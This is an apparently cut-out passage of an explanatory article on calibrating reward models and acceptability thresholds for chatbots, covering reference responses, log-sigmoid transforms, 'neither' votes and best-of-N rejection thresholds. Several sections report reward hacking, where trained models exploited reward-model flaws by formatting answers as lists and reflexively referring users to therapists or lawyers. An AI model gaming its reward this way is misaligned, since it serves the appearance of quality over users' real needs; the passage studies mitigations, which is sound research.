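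Suppose a response has a true quality of 5 and the annotator gives range and rank equal weight. The last column converts the result to a scale from 0 to 4.

| Qualities in the batch | $R$ | $F$ | $J$ | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, **5**, 6 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.775 | 3.1 |
| 4, **5**, 7, 8, 9 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.225 | 0.9 |

If 2 is the lowest acceptable rating, the response is acceptable in the weak batch but unacceptable in the strong one. A developer who collects new ratings after improving the chatbot could therefore raise the standard for acceptability unintentionally. Studies of wages, tips and the sweetness of drinks support range-frequency theory. *Do Student Evaluations of University Reflect Inaccurate Beliefs or Actual Experience?* applies the theory to judgments of acceptability, on the grounds that students can't judge whether, for example, a wait for feedback is acceptable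 without comparing it with other waits.

Context can remove almost all the absolute information from ratings. *Nudge and bias in subjective ratings?* reports experiments in which one group began by rating only very appealing computer icons and another only very unappealing ones. Both groups used the full scale, and their ratings did not differ. Reward data might be equally misleading if one annotator rated only excellent responses and another only terrible ones.

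Moral judgments have the same problem. *How to show that a cruel prank is worse* (2026) describes nine experiments in which people rated a humiliating prank as immoral as a war crime involving murder, or even worse. This pattern disappeared when people judged the acts against an explicit benchmark. People therefore seem to have known which act was worse, even though their original ratings didn't show it.

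The boundary between acceptable and unacceptable can also shift with how often bad items appear. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* notes that when targets are rare, people usually become more reluctant to report one, but that some experiments have found the opposite. The direction can depend on whether people learn after each case if they were right. Annotators who see few bad responses might therefore start to miss them or reject responses they would once have accepted. The rise in "both are bad" votes on Chatbot Arena, even for unchanged models, suggests that visitors' minimum standards rose as chatbots improved.

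These effects make ratings less absolute than they look, but ratings are still useful. Mixing good and bad responses in every batch, randomising the order and repeating some fixed examples should all help. The developer could also use the repeated examples to check whether annotators' standards had changed.

### The same trade-off in linguistics

Linguists have long had to choose between comparisons and absolute judgments, because much of their evidence is native speakers' opinions of whether a sentence sounds acceptable. Schütze and Sprouse describe the main options in *Judgment Data*. In a forced-choice task, speakers pick the more acceptable of two sentences. In a yes/no task, they accept or reject one sentence at a time, and in a rating task, they score each sentence on a scale, such as 1 to 7.

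Forced choice is the best of these methods at detecting small differences, but it doesn't show where either sentence lies on the acceptability scale. For example, English speakers would probably prefer "What did Mary hear the rumour that John bought?" to "What did Mary rumour the hear that John bought?", but that choice alone wouldn't show that they reject both.

A yes/no task records whether a speaker rejects a sentence, but Schütze and Sprouse warn that speakers may draw the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable in different places, and that a speaker's boundary may not match the one the linguist cares about. Likewise, annotators of reward data may disagree about what is acceptable, and even when they agree, their boundary may not be the one the developer wants.

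Linguists have also asked speakers to judge each sentence as a multiple of a reference sentence. If the reference is worth 100, a sentence twice as acceptable should get 200. But speakers turned out to be unable to judge such ratios. Schütze and Sprouse suggest this may be because acceptability has no meaningful zero. The benchmark in the war-crime experiments may therefore have helped by giving everyone the same point of comparison, even if people can't really judge that one act is three times as bad as another.

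Still, absolute judgments can be reliable in aggregate. Sprouse and Almeida tested 469 data points from a syntax textbook on 440 people, using yes/no questions and ratings of acceptability as a multiple of a reference sentence's. At most 2% of the data points failed to replicate. Textbook examples are probably clearer than most, just as an answer that recommends an overdose is easier to reject than one that is slightly vague.

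### What badly calibrated ratings still carry

Keeping only the order of each annotator's ratings avoids the problem that one annotator's 4 may be another's 2, but it also discards useful information. *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (Wang and Shah, 2018) proves that this is true even when nothing is known about how each person uses the scale.

The simplest case has two items and two reviewers. Each reviewer scores one item, chosen at random. A reviewer always gives a better item a higher score than a worse one, but the scale can otherwise be distorted in any way. Neither reviewer sees both items, so there are no rankings to use, and anyone who ignores the scores has only a 50% chance of guessing which item is better.

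When two reviewers each score a different item, picking the item with the higher score doesn't always beat guessing. Suppose a lenient reviewer would give the good item 1.0 and the bad one 0.6, while a strict reviewer would give them 0.4 and 0. The lenient reviewer's item always gets the higher score, so if the items are assigned at random, this rule is right only half the time. Wang and Shah prove that no deterministic rule can beat guessing for every possible pair of reviewers.

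A rule with some randomness can. It picks the higher-scoring item with probability

$$\frac{1 + w(g)}{2}, \qquad w(g) = \frac{g}{1+g}$$

where $g$ is the gap between the two scores. The larger the gap, the more the rule trusts the scores.

| | Good item's score | Bad item's score | Gap | Chance of picking the good item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient reviewer gets the good item | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 75% |
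| Strict reviewer gets the good item | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 42% |

On average, the rule is right 58% of the time. To see why it always beats 50%, write $L$ and $S$ for the lenient and strict reviewers' scores, and add up the good item's lead in the two cases:

$$
\begin{aligned}
&[L(\text{good}) - S(\text{bad})] + [S(\text{good}) - L(\text{bad})]\\
&= [L(\text{good}) - L(\text{bad})] + [S(\text{good}) - S(\text{bad})] > 0
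\end{aligned}
$$

Both brackets in the second line are positive because each reviewer prefers the good item. So if the good item scores lower in one case, it must score higher by a wider margin in the other, and the rule gives more weight to the larger gap.

This robustness makes the randomised rule less accurate when reviewers use the scale identically. Always picking the higher score would then make no mistakes, but in a simulation the randomised rule's error rate was only about a quarter lower than that of guessing. A developer with good reason to think that annotators are well calibrated should use their ratings more directly.

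The theorem also can't provide a floor, because it is about finding the better item. In the example, the strict reviewer gives a good item 0.4 and the lenient one gives a bad item 0.6, so no single cut-off could accept the good item and reject the bad one. If each reviewer's scale can be distorted in any way, 0.6 might be one reviewer's highest score and another's lowest. To set a floor, the developer needs more information, such as which items each reviewer considers acceptable.

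### Annotators with the same ranking and different floors

Even when annotators mark which responses they accept, they may set different thresholds for acceptability. Suppose a parent, a nurse and a pharmacist judge four answers to the question about a child's painkiller, and all three rank them in the order shown.

| Response | Parent | Nurse | Pharmacist |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct dose, with warnings | Accept | Accept | Accept |
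| B: correct dose, no warnings | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| C: "follow the label", with no dose | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| D: overdose | Reject | Reject | Reject |

The three annotators will agree on all six pairs of the four responses, but they have different standards. If the chatbot produces only B and C, the parent would accept either, the nurse would accept only B, and the pharmacist would reject both. A developer who checked only the comparisons would wrongly conclude that their standards are the same.

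The ordinal model can represent this disagreement by giving each annotator $j$ a separate cut-point $t_j$. The annotator then accepts a response with score $r$ with probability $\sigma(r - t_j)$. Suppose responses A, B, C and D score 3, 1, −1 and −3, and the cut-points are −2 for the parent, 0 for the nurse and 2 for the pharmacist. The parent then has a 95% chance of accepting B, the nurse 73% and the pharmacist 27%. A model with one cut-point at 0 would predict 73% for all three and treat the pharmacist's rejections as noise.

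These cut-points can't be estimated from comparisons, because each one is a constant that cancels out. To estimate them, the developer has to record who gave each label and collect several from each annotator, including some for responses near that person's cut-point. Averaging the labels first would make it impossible to tell a strict annotator, who consistently rejects the same kinds of response, from a careless one, who wrongly accepts some responses and wrongly rejects others.

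In Bansal and colleagues' data, people gave a large share of responses the top rating of 7, but GPT-3.5 gave it to fewer than 5%. A developer who kept only responses rated 7 would get very different datasets depending on whose ratings they used. The gap could reflect different standards or just different uses of the number 7, and an accept/reject label would help to show which.

Two public chatbot datasets could help show how often people have different floors for what they consider acceptable. In part of DICES, more than 100 raters labelled the safety of the same 350 conversations, so an analyst can check whether some raters consistently reject more than others. In PRISM, 1,500 people from 75 countries scored several chatbots' answers to their own prompts from 1 to 100. The scores show how each person ranked the answers and give some idea of how good they thought each one was, but participants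 did not mark the score at which an answer became acceptable. They also wrote different prompts, so someone with a low average might be strict or might have received worse answers.

### Ballots with a ranking and a line

The political scientist Steven Brams and the economist Remzi Sanver proposed a ballot that records both kinds of judgment. Voters rank the candidates and mark which ones they approve of. On such a ballot, the parent would rank the responses A, B, C, D and draw a line after C, the last acceptable one. The nurse would draw the line after B and the pharmacist after A. Annotators could fill in the same ballot for chatbot responses, and it would take little longer than a ranking alone.

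Under preference approval voting, one of Brams and Sanver's rules, if only one candidate has majority approval, that candidate wins. If several do, the rankings decide, and the winner is the one a majority prefers to each of the others. If there is no such candidate because the majorities form a cycle, the most approved candidate in the cycle wins. In the example, A and B both have majority approval and everyone prefers A to B, so A wins.

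But a developer who wants an acceptability floor can't use this rule unchanged. An election has to fill the post, so the most approved candidate wins even without majority approval. If C and D were the only candidates, C would win with only the parent's approval. When no response is acceptable, a chatbot can decline to answer or generate another one.

The rule also lets a majority overrule an expert. Suppose all three annotators accept a plain answer, but the parent and the nurse also accept a more reassuring one and prefer it, while the pharmacist rejects it as dangerous. The reassuring answer wins because both answers have majority approval and two of the three annotators prefer it. The pharmacist's rejection is on the ballot, but the developer would need a different rule to act on it, such as requiring everyone's approval or giving the pharmacist a veto on questions about doses.

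## Using a reference response as the threshold

Instead of asking annotators where acceptability begins, a developer can point to an example. The developer picks one response to a prompt, the reference response, and counts any other response to that prompt as good enough if it is at least as good. The reward model can score the reference like any other response, so this works even with a model trained only on comparisons. Write $y_0$ for the reference and subtract its score:

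$$d(x,y) = r(x,y) - r(x,y_0)$$

The prompt's unknown constant cancels, and zero now means "as good as the reference".

Suppose a reward model gives these scores to five answers to the parent's question about a child's painkiller:

| Response | Score | Minus the correct answer's score | Minus the refusal's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct dose, with warnings | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| "Follow the label", with no dose | 4 | −2 | 1 |
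| Refusal: "I can't advise on doses" | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| Overdose, clear | 2 | −4 | −1 |
| Overdose, muddled | 1 | −5 | −2 |

All five raw scores are above zero, but zero has no special meaning for raw scores. Subtracting the refusal's score from each puts both overdose answers below zero, while the vague answer passes. The vague answer also fails if the correct answer is the reference instead.

The comparisons still contain no judgment about what is acceptable. The developer makes that judgment when choosing the reference, so each prompt needs one absolute judgment instead of one per response.

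### One anchor for all prompts, or one for each

The reference has to answer the same prompt as the response being judged. Subtracting the score of one good limerick from every score in a dataset of 10,000 prompts would fix the constant for one prompt and leave the other 9,999 undetermined. A stock refusal works as a per-prompt reference even though its wording never changes, because the reward model scores it together with each prompt and so gives it a different score each time.

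OpenAI's early work used a method between absolute judgments and pairwise preferences. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained a reward model on comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, then shifted its scores so that the summaries written by the original posters averaged 0. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, did the same for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Since adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the loss, they chose one that made the answers written by their contractors average 0.

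An average of zero over all prompts leaves each prompt's own offset free. Suppose there are only two prompts, and the table shows two sets of scores:

| Response | First set | Second set | Minus own reference, both sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painkiller prompt, human-written answer | 6 | −6 | 0 |
| Painkiller prompt, clear overdose | 2 | −10 | −4 |
| Ordinary question, human-written answer | −6 | 6 | 0 |
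| Ordinary question, slightly less clear answer | −7 | 5 | −1 |

The human-written answers average 0 in both sets, and both sets fit same-prompt comparisons equally well. But a cut-off at zero accepts the overdose answer and rejects two good answers in the first set, while in the second it rejects the overdose answer and accepts the two good ones. A trained network's scores are unlikely to be this erratic, but the normalisation doesn't prevent it.

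Shifting every score by the same constant is harmless for reinforcement learning, since it doesn't change the optimum of the KL-penalised objective. But a positive InstructGPT score doesn't mean that a response is better than a person's answer to the same prompt.

Human-written text is not always a high standard either. Stiennon and colleagues' labelers preferred summaries from a small model trained on human feedback over the posters' own summaries 61% of the time. They gave only 23% of the posters' summaries full marks for overall quality. For news articles, they preferred the article's first three sentences over the reference summary.

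### The log-sigmoid of the difference

Subtraction gives a score with a usable zero, but a developer still has to decide how much a response should gain from beating the reference by a wide margin. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive an answer from a definition of the goal. They want the trained model to keep the starting model's probabilities but reweight them by the chance that each response is good:

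$$\pi^*(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\; P(\text{good}\mid x,y)^{1/\beta}$$

As before, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, which is a different thing from the reference response $y_0$. The optimum of the KL-penalised objective for a reward $u$ has the same form, with $e^{u(x,y)/\beta}$ as the last factor. The two match if $u$ is the logarithm of the chance that the response is good. Wang and colleagues define "good" as preferred to the reference, and the Bradley-Terry model puts that chance at $\sigma(d)$. So

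$$u(x,y) = \log \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y_0)\big)$$

The subtraction has to come first because otherwise an unknown constant would determine which part of the curve the responses fall on, as with the squashed sums earlier.

| $d$ | Chance of beating the reference | $u$ | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 2% | −4.02 | |
| −2 | 12% | −2.13 | 1.89 |
| 0 | 50% | −0.69 | 1.43 |
| 2 | 88% | −0.13 | 0.57 |
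| 4 | 98% | −0.02 | 0.11 |

Far below the reference, each extra point of score is worth nearly a full point of reward. Above it, the gains shrink because a chance can't exceed 100%, so $u$ can't exceed 0. For example, if two responses beat the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time, training on raw scores with $\beta=1$ multiplies the relative probability of the better one by 10, while training on $u$ multiplies it by only 1.01. The smaller change seems right, since a reward model probably can't reliably tell two such responses apart.

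### Adding rewards as a kind of "and"

The logarithm also helps when a response should be both helpful and harmless. Adding the logarithms of the two probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. If the two judgments are independent for a given response, the product is the probability that the response is both helpful and harmless.

In an example from the paper, one response has a 90% chance of beating the reference on each of two properties, and another has a 45% chance on the first and 99% on the second. Their raw scores add up to the same total, 4.4, so training on the sum favours neither. The products of their probabilities are 0.81 and 0.45, so training on the transformed rewards raises the balanced response's probability relative to the other's by a factor of 1.8.

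This is less strict than requiring every property to pass. A response with a 20% chance of being harmless enough and a 99% chance of being helpful enough scores 0.198, higher than the 0.16 for a response with a 40% chance of each.

### Choosing the reference, and what happened in training

For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used variations on "I can't answer that" as the reference. A refusal sets too low a standard for helpfulness, so there they sampled 64 responses to each prompt from the starting model and trained two small predictors, one for the average score and one for the spread. They used these to estimate the 85th percentile score for each prompt, which served as the reference. Because this reference is a score and not an actual response, nobody can read it to check whether it is acceptable.

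When they combined the two properties, they lowered the helpfulness reference to the 75th percentile and used the median for harmlessness. The references serve the same purpose as weights here, because lowering the reference for one property makes its reward level off sooner, so training concentrates on the other.

They trained a small PaLM 2 model on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. At every distance from the starting model, the transformed reward gave a higher win rate than the raw one, according to both a larger reward model and a separate language model. It also reduced reward hacking, where a model learns to exploit flaws in the reward model instead of giving better answers. Models trained on raw scores increasingly formatted everything as lists and told people to see a therapist or a lawyer. Models trained on the transformed reward did both less often.

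The ablations are the most relevant evidence about the zero point. Subtracting the reference score without applying the log-sigmoid made no difference, as expected, because the reference score cancels in the KL-penalised objective. Applying the log-sigmoid without subtracting the reference score, which treats a raw score of 0 as the threshold for every prompt, did worse than using raw scores, so 0 was evidently not a sensible threshold.

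None of this measures acceptability, since a win meant beating the starting model's responses or some percentile of them.

### How much of the benefit comes from the reference?

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, use the chance of beating the reference, $\sigma(d)$, without taking its logarithm. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with several versions of the reward and compared the results with the starting model:

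| Reward | Win rate, adjusted for length |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Log-sigmoid, with an 85th-percentile reference | 47.6% |
| Score rescaled by the lowest and highest seen so far | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid of the difference from reference responses | 70.8% |

The raw score led to severe reward hacking, and the log-sigmoid didn't prevent it in this setting. The method in the third row uses no reference and comes close to the best result, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from keeping rewards within bounds. The reference probably helps too, because sigmoid-like curves worked better with the subtraction than without it. One reference per prompt was enough. Fu and colleagues report that their method does little to improve the best checkpoint of a run and mainly keeps training from collapsing afterwards.

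The sigmoid is less suitable than the log-sigmoid for enforcing a minimum standard, because training on it gives hardly any push away from the very worst responses. Raising a response from 6 points below the reference to 4 points below gains 1.98 under the log-sigmoid but only 0.02 under the sigmoid.

The effect also depends on the training algorithm. Under GRPO, subtracting the reference score changes nothing, because the score cancels when the algorithm subtracts the group's average. Applying a sigmoid to the difference changes the relative sizes of the advantages, but the least bad of several overdoses can still get a positive advantage.

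### Letting a judge make the comparison

Some recent systems skip the subtraction and ask a language model to compare each new response with the reference directly. Xu and colleagues reward a response with the probability the judge assigns to it beating a stored answer to the same prompt. With a 70-billion-parameter model, this method scored 52.3 overall on an internal test, compared with 50.9 for ordinary training. Results on public benchmarks were mixed, with a science score rising from 52.1 to 55.1 and a coding score falling from 47.4 to 45.9.

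Judges often favour whichever response comes first, and this can shift the threshold. Xu and colleagues average the two orders, so a response identical to the reference gets exactly 50%. In *Writing-RL*, Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) always put the new response second, to make the task harder and halve the number of judge calls. A response then has to be somewhat better than the reference to win, but nobody has measured how much better. The wording of the prompt could also shift the threshold. One judge prompt in *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the reference as high-quality and the other response as one that "may need improvement", which may well bias the judge towards the reference.

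In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reward each response according to how many of the prompt's eight reference responses it beats. A Llama model trained this way won 39.4% of comparisons with GPT-4 on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, or 41.3% when the judge voted eight times on each pair. It won 35.8% when the reward was the probability of beating one response from the model in training. Rewarding responses for beating each other, with no references, gave 38.7%, or 40.0% with voting, so here too most of the improvement did not depend on a fixed standard.

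### Unacceptable references

If the reference is the muddled response recommending an overdose, the clear response recommending one scores +1 and passes. This can easily happen when references come from a model. For example, *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) samples baseline responses from the starting model and uses their scores as a penalty. If that model usually recommends an overdose, the baseline responses usually will too, and taking the 85th percentile only selects one of the better-written ones.

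A pharmacist could check each reference, since checking one answer per prompt is far less work than checking every answer the model might produce. Using a stock refusal as the reference avoids even that work, but a refusal isn't acceptable for every prompt. If the parent writes that the child has already swallowed too many tablets, "I can't answer that" is a terrible reply, and a response can be better than that and still be dangerous.

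### References that are too strong

If the reference response is excellent, only excellent responses count as acceptable. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues set the threshold at the 85th percentile, deliberately counting about 85% of the starting model's responses as not good enough. That is useful for training but would be absurd as a rule for what to show users.

Stronger references do make better training targets, up to a point. Xu and colleagues varied theirs by sampling several responses from the starting model and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest or lowest:

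| Reference | Overall score after training |
|---|---|
| Worst of 5 | 40.1 |
| A single sample | 39.2 |
| Best of 5 | 40.7 |
| Best of 30 | 41.7 |
| Best of 50 | 41.2 |

Using the worst of five samples as the reference worked slightly better than using a single sample. Xu and colleagues attribute this to stability, since single samples are good for some prompts and bad for others. This matters when the reference serves as a threshold, because a reference whose quality varies between prompts sets a different standard for each.

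A middling reference works best for ranking models. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models as the common opponent on a 750-prompt benchmark. The strongest, OpenAI's o3, beat every other model on about 500 prompts, so those prompts were of little use for ranking the others. A floor has a different purpose, which is to identify unacceptable responses. If every response to a prompt loses to a barely acceptable reference, the developer still learns that none of them is acceptable.

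A barely acceptable reference is therefore the natural choice, though someone has to write one for each prompt. Safe RLHF, covered later, uses an imagined one. A developer with only excellent references could instead accept any response within, say, 2 points of them. But points measure how strongly annotators prefer one response to another, not how much harm a response does. A curt answer with the right dose and a friendly one with a slightly excessive dose might both score 2 points below the reference, and both would be accepted.

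### References that move

A reference drawn from the model in training changes as the model does. Wang, Zhu and colleagues point out that as the model improves, its references become harder to beat, so a response of unchanged quality receives a lower reward. A decline in the model seems more dangerous when the reference is meant to set a minimum standard. If training goes wrong and the model starts recommending overdoses, the references will recommend them too, and a response that recommends an overdose can still beat the reference by being better written.

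Drawing references from a frozen model solves this. But once the model being trained beats these references almost every time, the reward stops distinguishing good responses from better ones. Lei and colleagues address this by starting each prompt with a response from the initial model and replacing it with a stronger one whenever the new model wins. Their 7-billion-parameter writing model's average score across three benchmarks rose from 82.2 to 84.5, though they also selected the training prompts carefully, which may account for some of the gain. A developer who wants the model to keep improving but also wants a fixed minimum standard could use the first reference to decide what to accept and the later ones only for training.

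### When the reference's score is wrong

An error in scoring the reference shifts the threshold for every response to the prompt, while an error on any other response affects only that response. Suppose the reward model has rarely seen refusals and gives the refusal in the painkiller example a score of 1 instead of 3. The clear overdose response then scores +1 relative to the reference instead of −1, and the muddled one scores 0 instead of −2.

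Xu and colleagues took their references from the starting model partly to avoid this, because these responses resemble the ones the judge will compare them with. Even so, they think the decline beyond the best of 30 happened because the highest scores were no longer trustworthy. Averaging several references reduces random errors but doesn't help if the reward model underrates all refusals.

A reward model scores typical model outputs most reliably, but nobody has approved those as references, while references that people have written or approved may be unlike anything in its training data. The best remedy is probably to include the references in the comparison data, as Stiennon and colleagues did when they included the posters' own summaries among those that labelers compared. If the reference is a refusal, annotators judge whether each response is better than no answer, which is close to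 letting them reject both responses in a pair.

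## Letting annotators reject both responses

Comparing each response with a stock refusal shows whether it is better than no answer. A simpler way to collect this judgment is to give annotators a third button, "neither", beside A and B. Economists call this kind of choice an outside option, as when a shopper leaves without buying anything. Nobody has to write a reference response, and the annotator rather than the developer decides what is good enough for each prompt.

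### How a third choice sets the zero

Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, build a reward model on this choice, using a theory from the economist Daniel McFadden. An annotator's liking for each option is a score plus random noise, and the annotator picks whichever option comes out highest. Rejection has a score too, $r_0$, which represents the annotators' standard for that prompt. If the noise is independent for each option and follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the chance of choosing A is

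$$P(A) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_0} + e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}$$

This is the multinomial logit. Without the term for rejection, it is the Bradley-Terry model. Adding a constant to all three scores still changes nothing, so the developer can subtract $r_0$ from each of them, which sets the score for rejection to zero. With $s_A = r_A - r_0$ and $s_B = r_B - r_0$, the formulas become

$$P(A) = \frac{e^{s_A}}{1 + e^{s_A} + e^{s_B}}, \qquad P(\text{neither}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{s_A} + e^{s_B}}$$

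Dividing the first by the second leaves $e^{s_A}$, so

$$s_A = \log\frac{P(A)}{P(\text{neither})}$$

A response's score is therefore its log-odds of being chosen over rejection. A positive score means that annotators choose the response more often than they reject the pair, so zero marks the line between responses they want and responses they don't. Zero had no such meaning in the university example, where it was arbitrarily assigned to Stockholm.

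The table gives the predicted choices for two pairs in which A scores 1 point more than B.

| | Scores −1 and −2 | Scores 2 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of choosing A | 0.245 | 0.665 |
| Chance of choosing B | 0.090 | 0.245 |
| Chance of choosing neither | 0.665 | 0.090 |
| Chance of A, if the annotator picks a response | 0.731 | 0.731 |

A beats B equally often in both pairs, but the "neither" votes distinguish them easily.

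Training minimises the negative log probability of the annotator's choice. Suppose the clear and muddled overdose answers to the parent's painkiller question currently score 2 and 1, and an annotator chooses "neither". The loss is 2.41, and its gradient is 0.665 for the clear answer's score and 0.245 for the muddled one's. Training therefore lowers both scores, the higher one faster, whereas under Bradley-Terry one score always rises when the other falls.

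If the annotator sees only one response, the formula reduces to $\sigma(s)$, the accept/reject classifier described earlier. The third button combines that classifier with a comparison in one click.

### Why drawing more responses can make things worse

With a zero point, a best-of-N system can decline to answer when its best response scores below zero. But reward models overrate some responses, and picking the highest score out of many tends to select those. Rho and Lee call it a false acceptance when the winning response scores above zero but is unacceptable.

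Suppose every answer a chatbot gives to the parent recommends an overdose, and the reward model wrongly scores 5% of these answers above zero. The chance of a false acceptance is 5% with one draw, but with 32 independent draws the chance that at least one answer is accepted rises to $1 - 0.95^{32}$, or 81%.

This happens only on hard prompts, where good answers are rare, because more draws also bring more chances of a good answer. Rho and Lee argue that adding another bad response to the pool can turn a correct decision into a false acceptance, but never the reverse. When good answers are rare enough, this effect outweighs the small chance that the next draw is good. Enough draws will probably produce a good answer eventually, but the system may have accepted a bad one long before then.

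### Rho and Lee's experiment

Rho and Lee tested the method on movie reviews with simulated annotators. They trained a Gemma language model with 270 million parameters to write positive reviews, then gave it the openings of 12,000 negative reviews and sampled two continuations of each. They used a sentiment classifier to estimate the probability that each continuation was positive, and rescaled this probability to a score from −1 to 1. A score of 0, equivalent to a 50% chance of being positive, separated acceptable from unacceptable. To simulate each choice, they added Gumbel noise to the two scores and to a score of 0 for rejecting both, then recorded the option with the highest result. They trained the reward model on 10,000 of these choices.

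The noise had a standard deviation of about 1.28, which is large for scores that span only 2 points. Even when both continuations had the worst possible score, the simulated annotator would have accepted one of them 42% of the time. Real annotators with clear guidelines may well be more consistent.

As the number of draws rose from 1 to 32, false acceptances rose from 104 to 210, although the average true score of the chosen responses also improved. Rho and Lee say the test set has 1,000 prompts, but their detailed counts for each method add up to 2,000, so the percentages are safer to use than the counts.

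### Raising the threshold with the number of draws

To reduce false acceptances, Rho and Lee raise the threshold as the system draws more responses. They first look for hard prompts by sampling 150 responses to each of 500 prompts and counting how many the reward model scores above zero. They call a prompt hard if at most one of its 150 responses does, which would happen less than 1% of the time if the model's success rate were 5%.

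They then pool the scores from all the hard prompts. Let $F(r)$ be the share of these scores at or below $r$. The threshold for $N$ draws, $\tau_N$, solves

$$[F(\tau_N)]^N = F(0)$$

The left side is the chance that all $N$ draws score at or below $\tau_N$, and the right side is the chance that a single draw scores at or below 0. On hard prompts, the best of 32 draws therefore passes about as often as a single draw would with a threshold of zero. For example, if 99% of the pooled scores are at or below zero, the threshold for 32 draws is the score that only 0.03% of them exceed. If the formula gives a negative threshold, Rho and Lee use zero.

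In the experiment, the thresholds were 0.26 for 4 draws, 0.60 for 16 and 0.75 for 32. The system drew 16 responses and stopped if the best scored above 0.60. Otherwise it drew 16 more and stopped if the best of all 32 scored above 0.75. If none did, it could decline to answer.

| | Best of 32, threshold 0 | Two batches of 16, raised thresholds | Two batches of 16, threshold 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False acceptances | 210 | 63 | 225 |
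| Unacceptable winners that passed | 54.1% | 15.8% | 54.0% |
| Acceptable winners that passed | 95.4% | 65.7% | 95.4% |

The raised thresholds cut false acceptances by 70%, while the mean true score fell only from 0.486 to 0.466. But the system also rejected about a third of the acceptable responses. This is unsurprising because a true score of 0.75 corresponds to an 87% chance of being positive, and a response needed only a 50% chance to be acceptable. The small fall in the mean score probably doesn't reflect this loss, since the mean seems to include responses that the system would have withheld. Excluding them would most likely have raised the mean.

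Splitting the draws into batches saved time but did not reduce false acceptances. With a threshold of zero, two batches of 16 took 6.16 seconds on average, compared with 7.98 for 32 draws at once, and produced slightly more false acceptances.

The experiment is weaker evidence for the "neither" button itself. The best-of-32 baseline used the same reward model, trained on the same three-way choices, and more than half of its unacceptable winners still passed. The button has a clear advantage in theory because a Bradley-Terry model has no principled zero, but Rho and Lee did not test such a model, so the experiment does not measure that advantage.

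The calibration also relies on the reward model's own scores to identify hard prompts. If the reward model scores overdoses too highly, many of them will count as successes, and the painkiller prompt won't be classed as hard. A developer could avoid this by having people label some of the responses used for calibration.

Rho and Lee argue for the method partly because they think standards vary between prompts. They expect annotators to demand more from an answer to a factual question than from a piece of creative writing, and their reward model should learn this without estimating each standard separately. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it, because all the labels came from simulated annotators that used a threshold of 0 for every prompt.

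### What developers do with the votes

Some teams have collected similar votes from people and then discarded them. For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues let annotators choose "Neither response is valid" for pairs so bad that "trying to identify a winner is pointless". Annotators had to pick a winner in all other pairs, because the team wanted to discourage noncommittal answers and encourage a closer look at small differences. The team then excluded the "neither" votes. If one annotator rejected a pair and the others chose a winner, the pair could apparently still be used for training as an ordinary preference. The later HelpSteer3 dataset doesn't keep the votes either, because Wang and colleagues removed every pair that any annotator had rejected.

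Removing even some of the "neither" votes moves the zero point. If a developer keeps a random fraction $f$ of them, the ratio of A votes to "neither" votes grows by a factor of $1/f$, so every score rises by $-\log f$. Keeping a tenth of the votes raises every score by 2.3, so a response that should score −1 scores 1.3 instead. If the developer removes all of them, the model cannot learn a zero point, because raising every score always lowers the loss.

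Rho and Lee therefore warn against rebalancing the data when "neither" is much more or less common than the other choices. They suggest treating a high rejection rate as a sign that the language model needs more training.

Researchers who use votes from Chatbot Arena differ in how they handle "both bad" votes. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) excludes them before fitting a Bradley-Terry model. Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) keep them in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, which trains language models on up to 1.5 million votes to predict, from the prompt alone, how well each of 130 chatbots would answer.

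To use the "both bad" votes, Frick and colleagues imagine a fictitious bad chatbot with a score of zero. The chance of a "both bad" vote is then $1/(1+e^{s_A}+e^{s_B})$, which is Rho and Lee's formula for "neither". A further parameter, $\lambda$, allows for ties:

$$P(A) = \frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_A} + \lambda e^{s_B} + 1}$$

When $\lambda$ is 1, ties have zero probability and the model is the same as Rho and Lee's. Larger values of $\lambda$ make ties more likely.

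A system that used these scores to send each prompt to the most promising chatbot reached first place on Chatbot Arena in January 2025, with a rating of 1389 against 1364 for the best single chatbot. This supports the rankings, but choosing the best chatbot doesn't require a zero. The scores also describe chatbots, not individual responses, so a developer could use them to predict that most chatbots will answer a prompt badly, but not to check a particular answer about a child's dose.

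"Both bad" votes also help track whether users are becoming more satisfied with the best models' answers, which a ranking would not show. In the talk *What Do Models Still Suck At?*, Gostev (2026), a member of Arena's staff, reports the share of these votes in battles between the top 25 models. It was 17–20% before reasoning models arrived, about 12% after OpenAI's o1, and about 9% in the latest period. For maths it started at around 25–27% and fell substantially, while medicine, finance and law improved less.

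### A zero that moves over time

These figures also depend on voters' standards, which rose between 2023 and 2024. Chen and colleagues found 14 pairs of unchanged models that voters had judged often in both years. The share of "both are bad" votes rose for every pair, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. The odds of choosing a response instead of rejecting both fell from 5.5 to 3.3, which corresponds to a drop of 0.5 in every score under the outside-option model. A developer who fitted this model to each year's votes separately would conclude that all the judged models had become worse.

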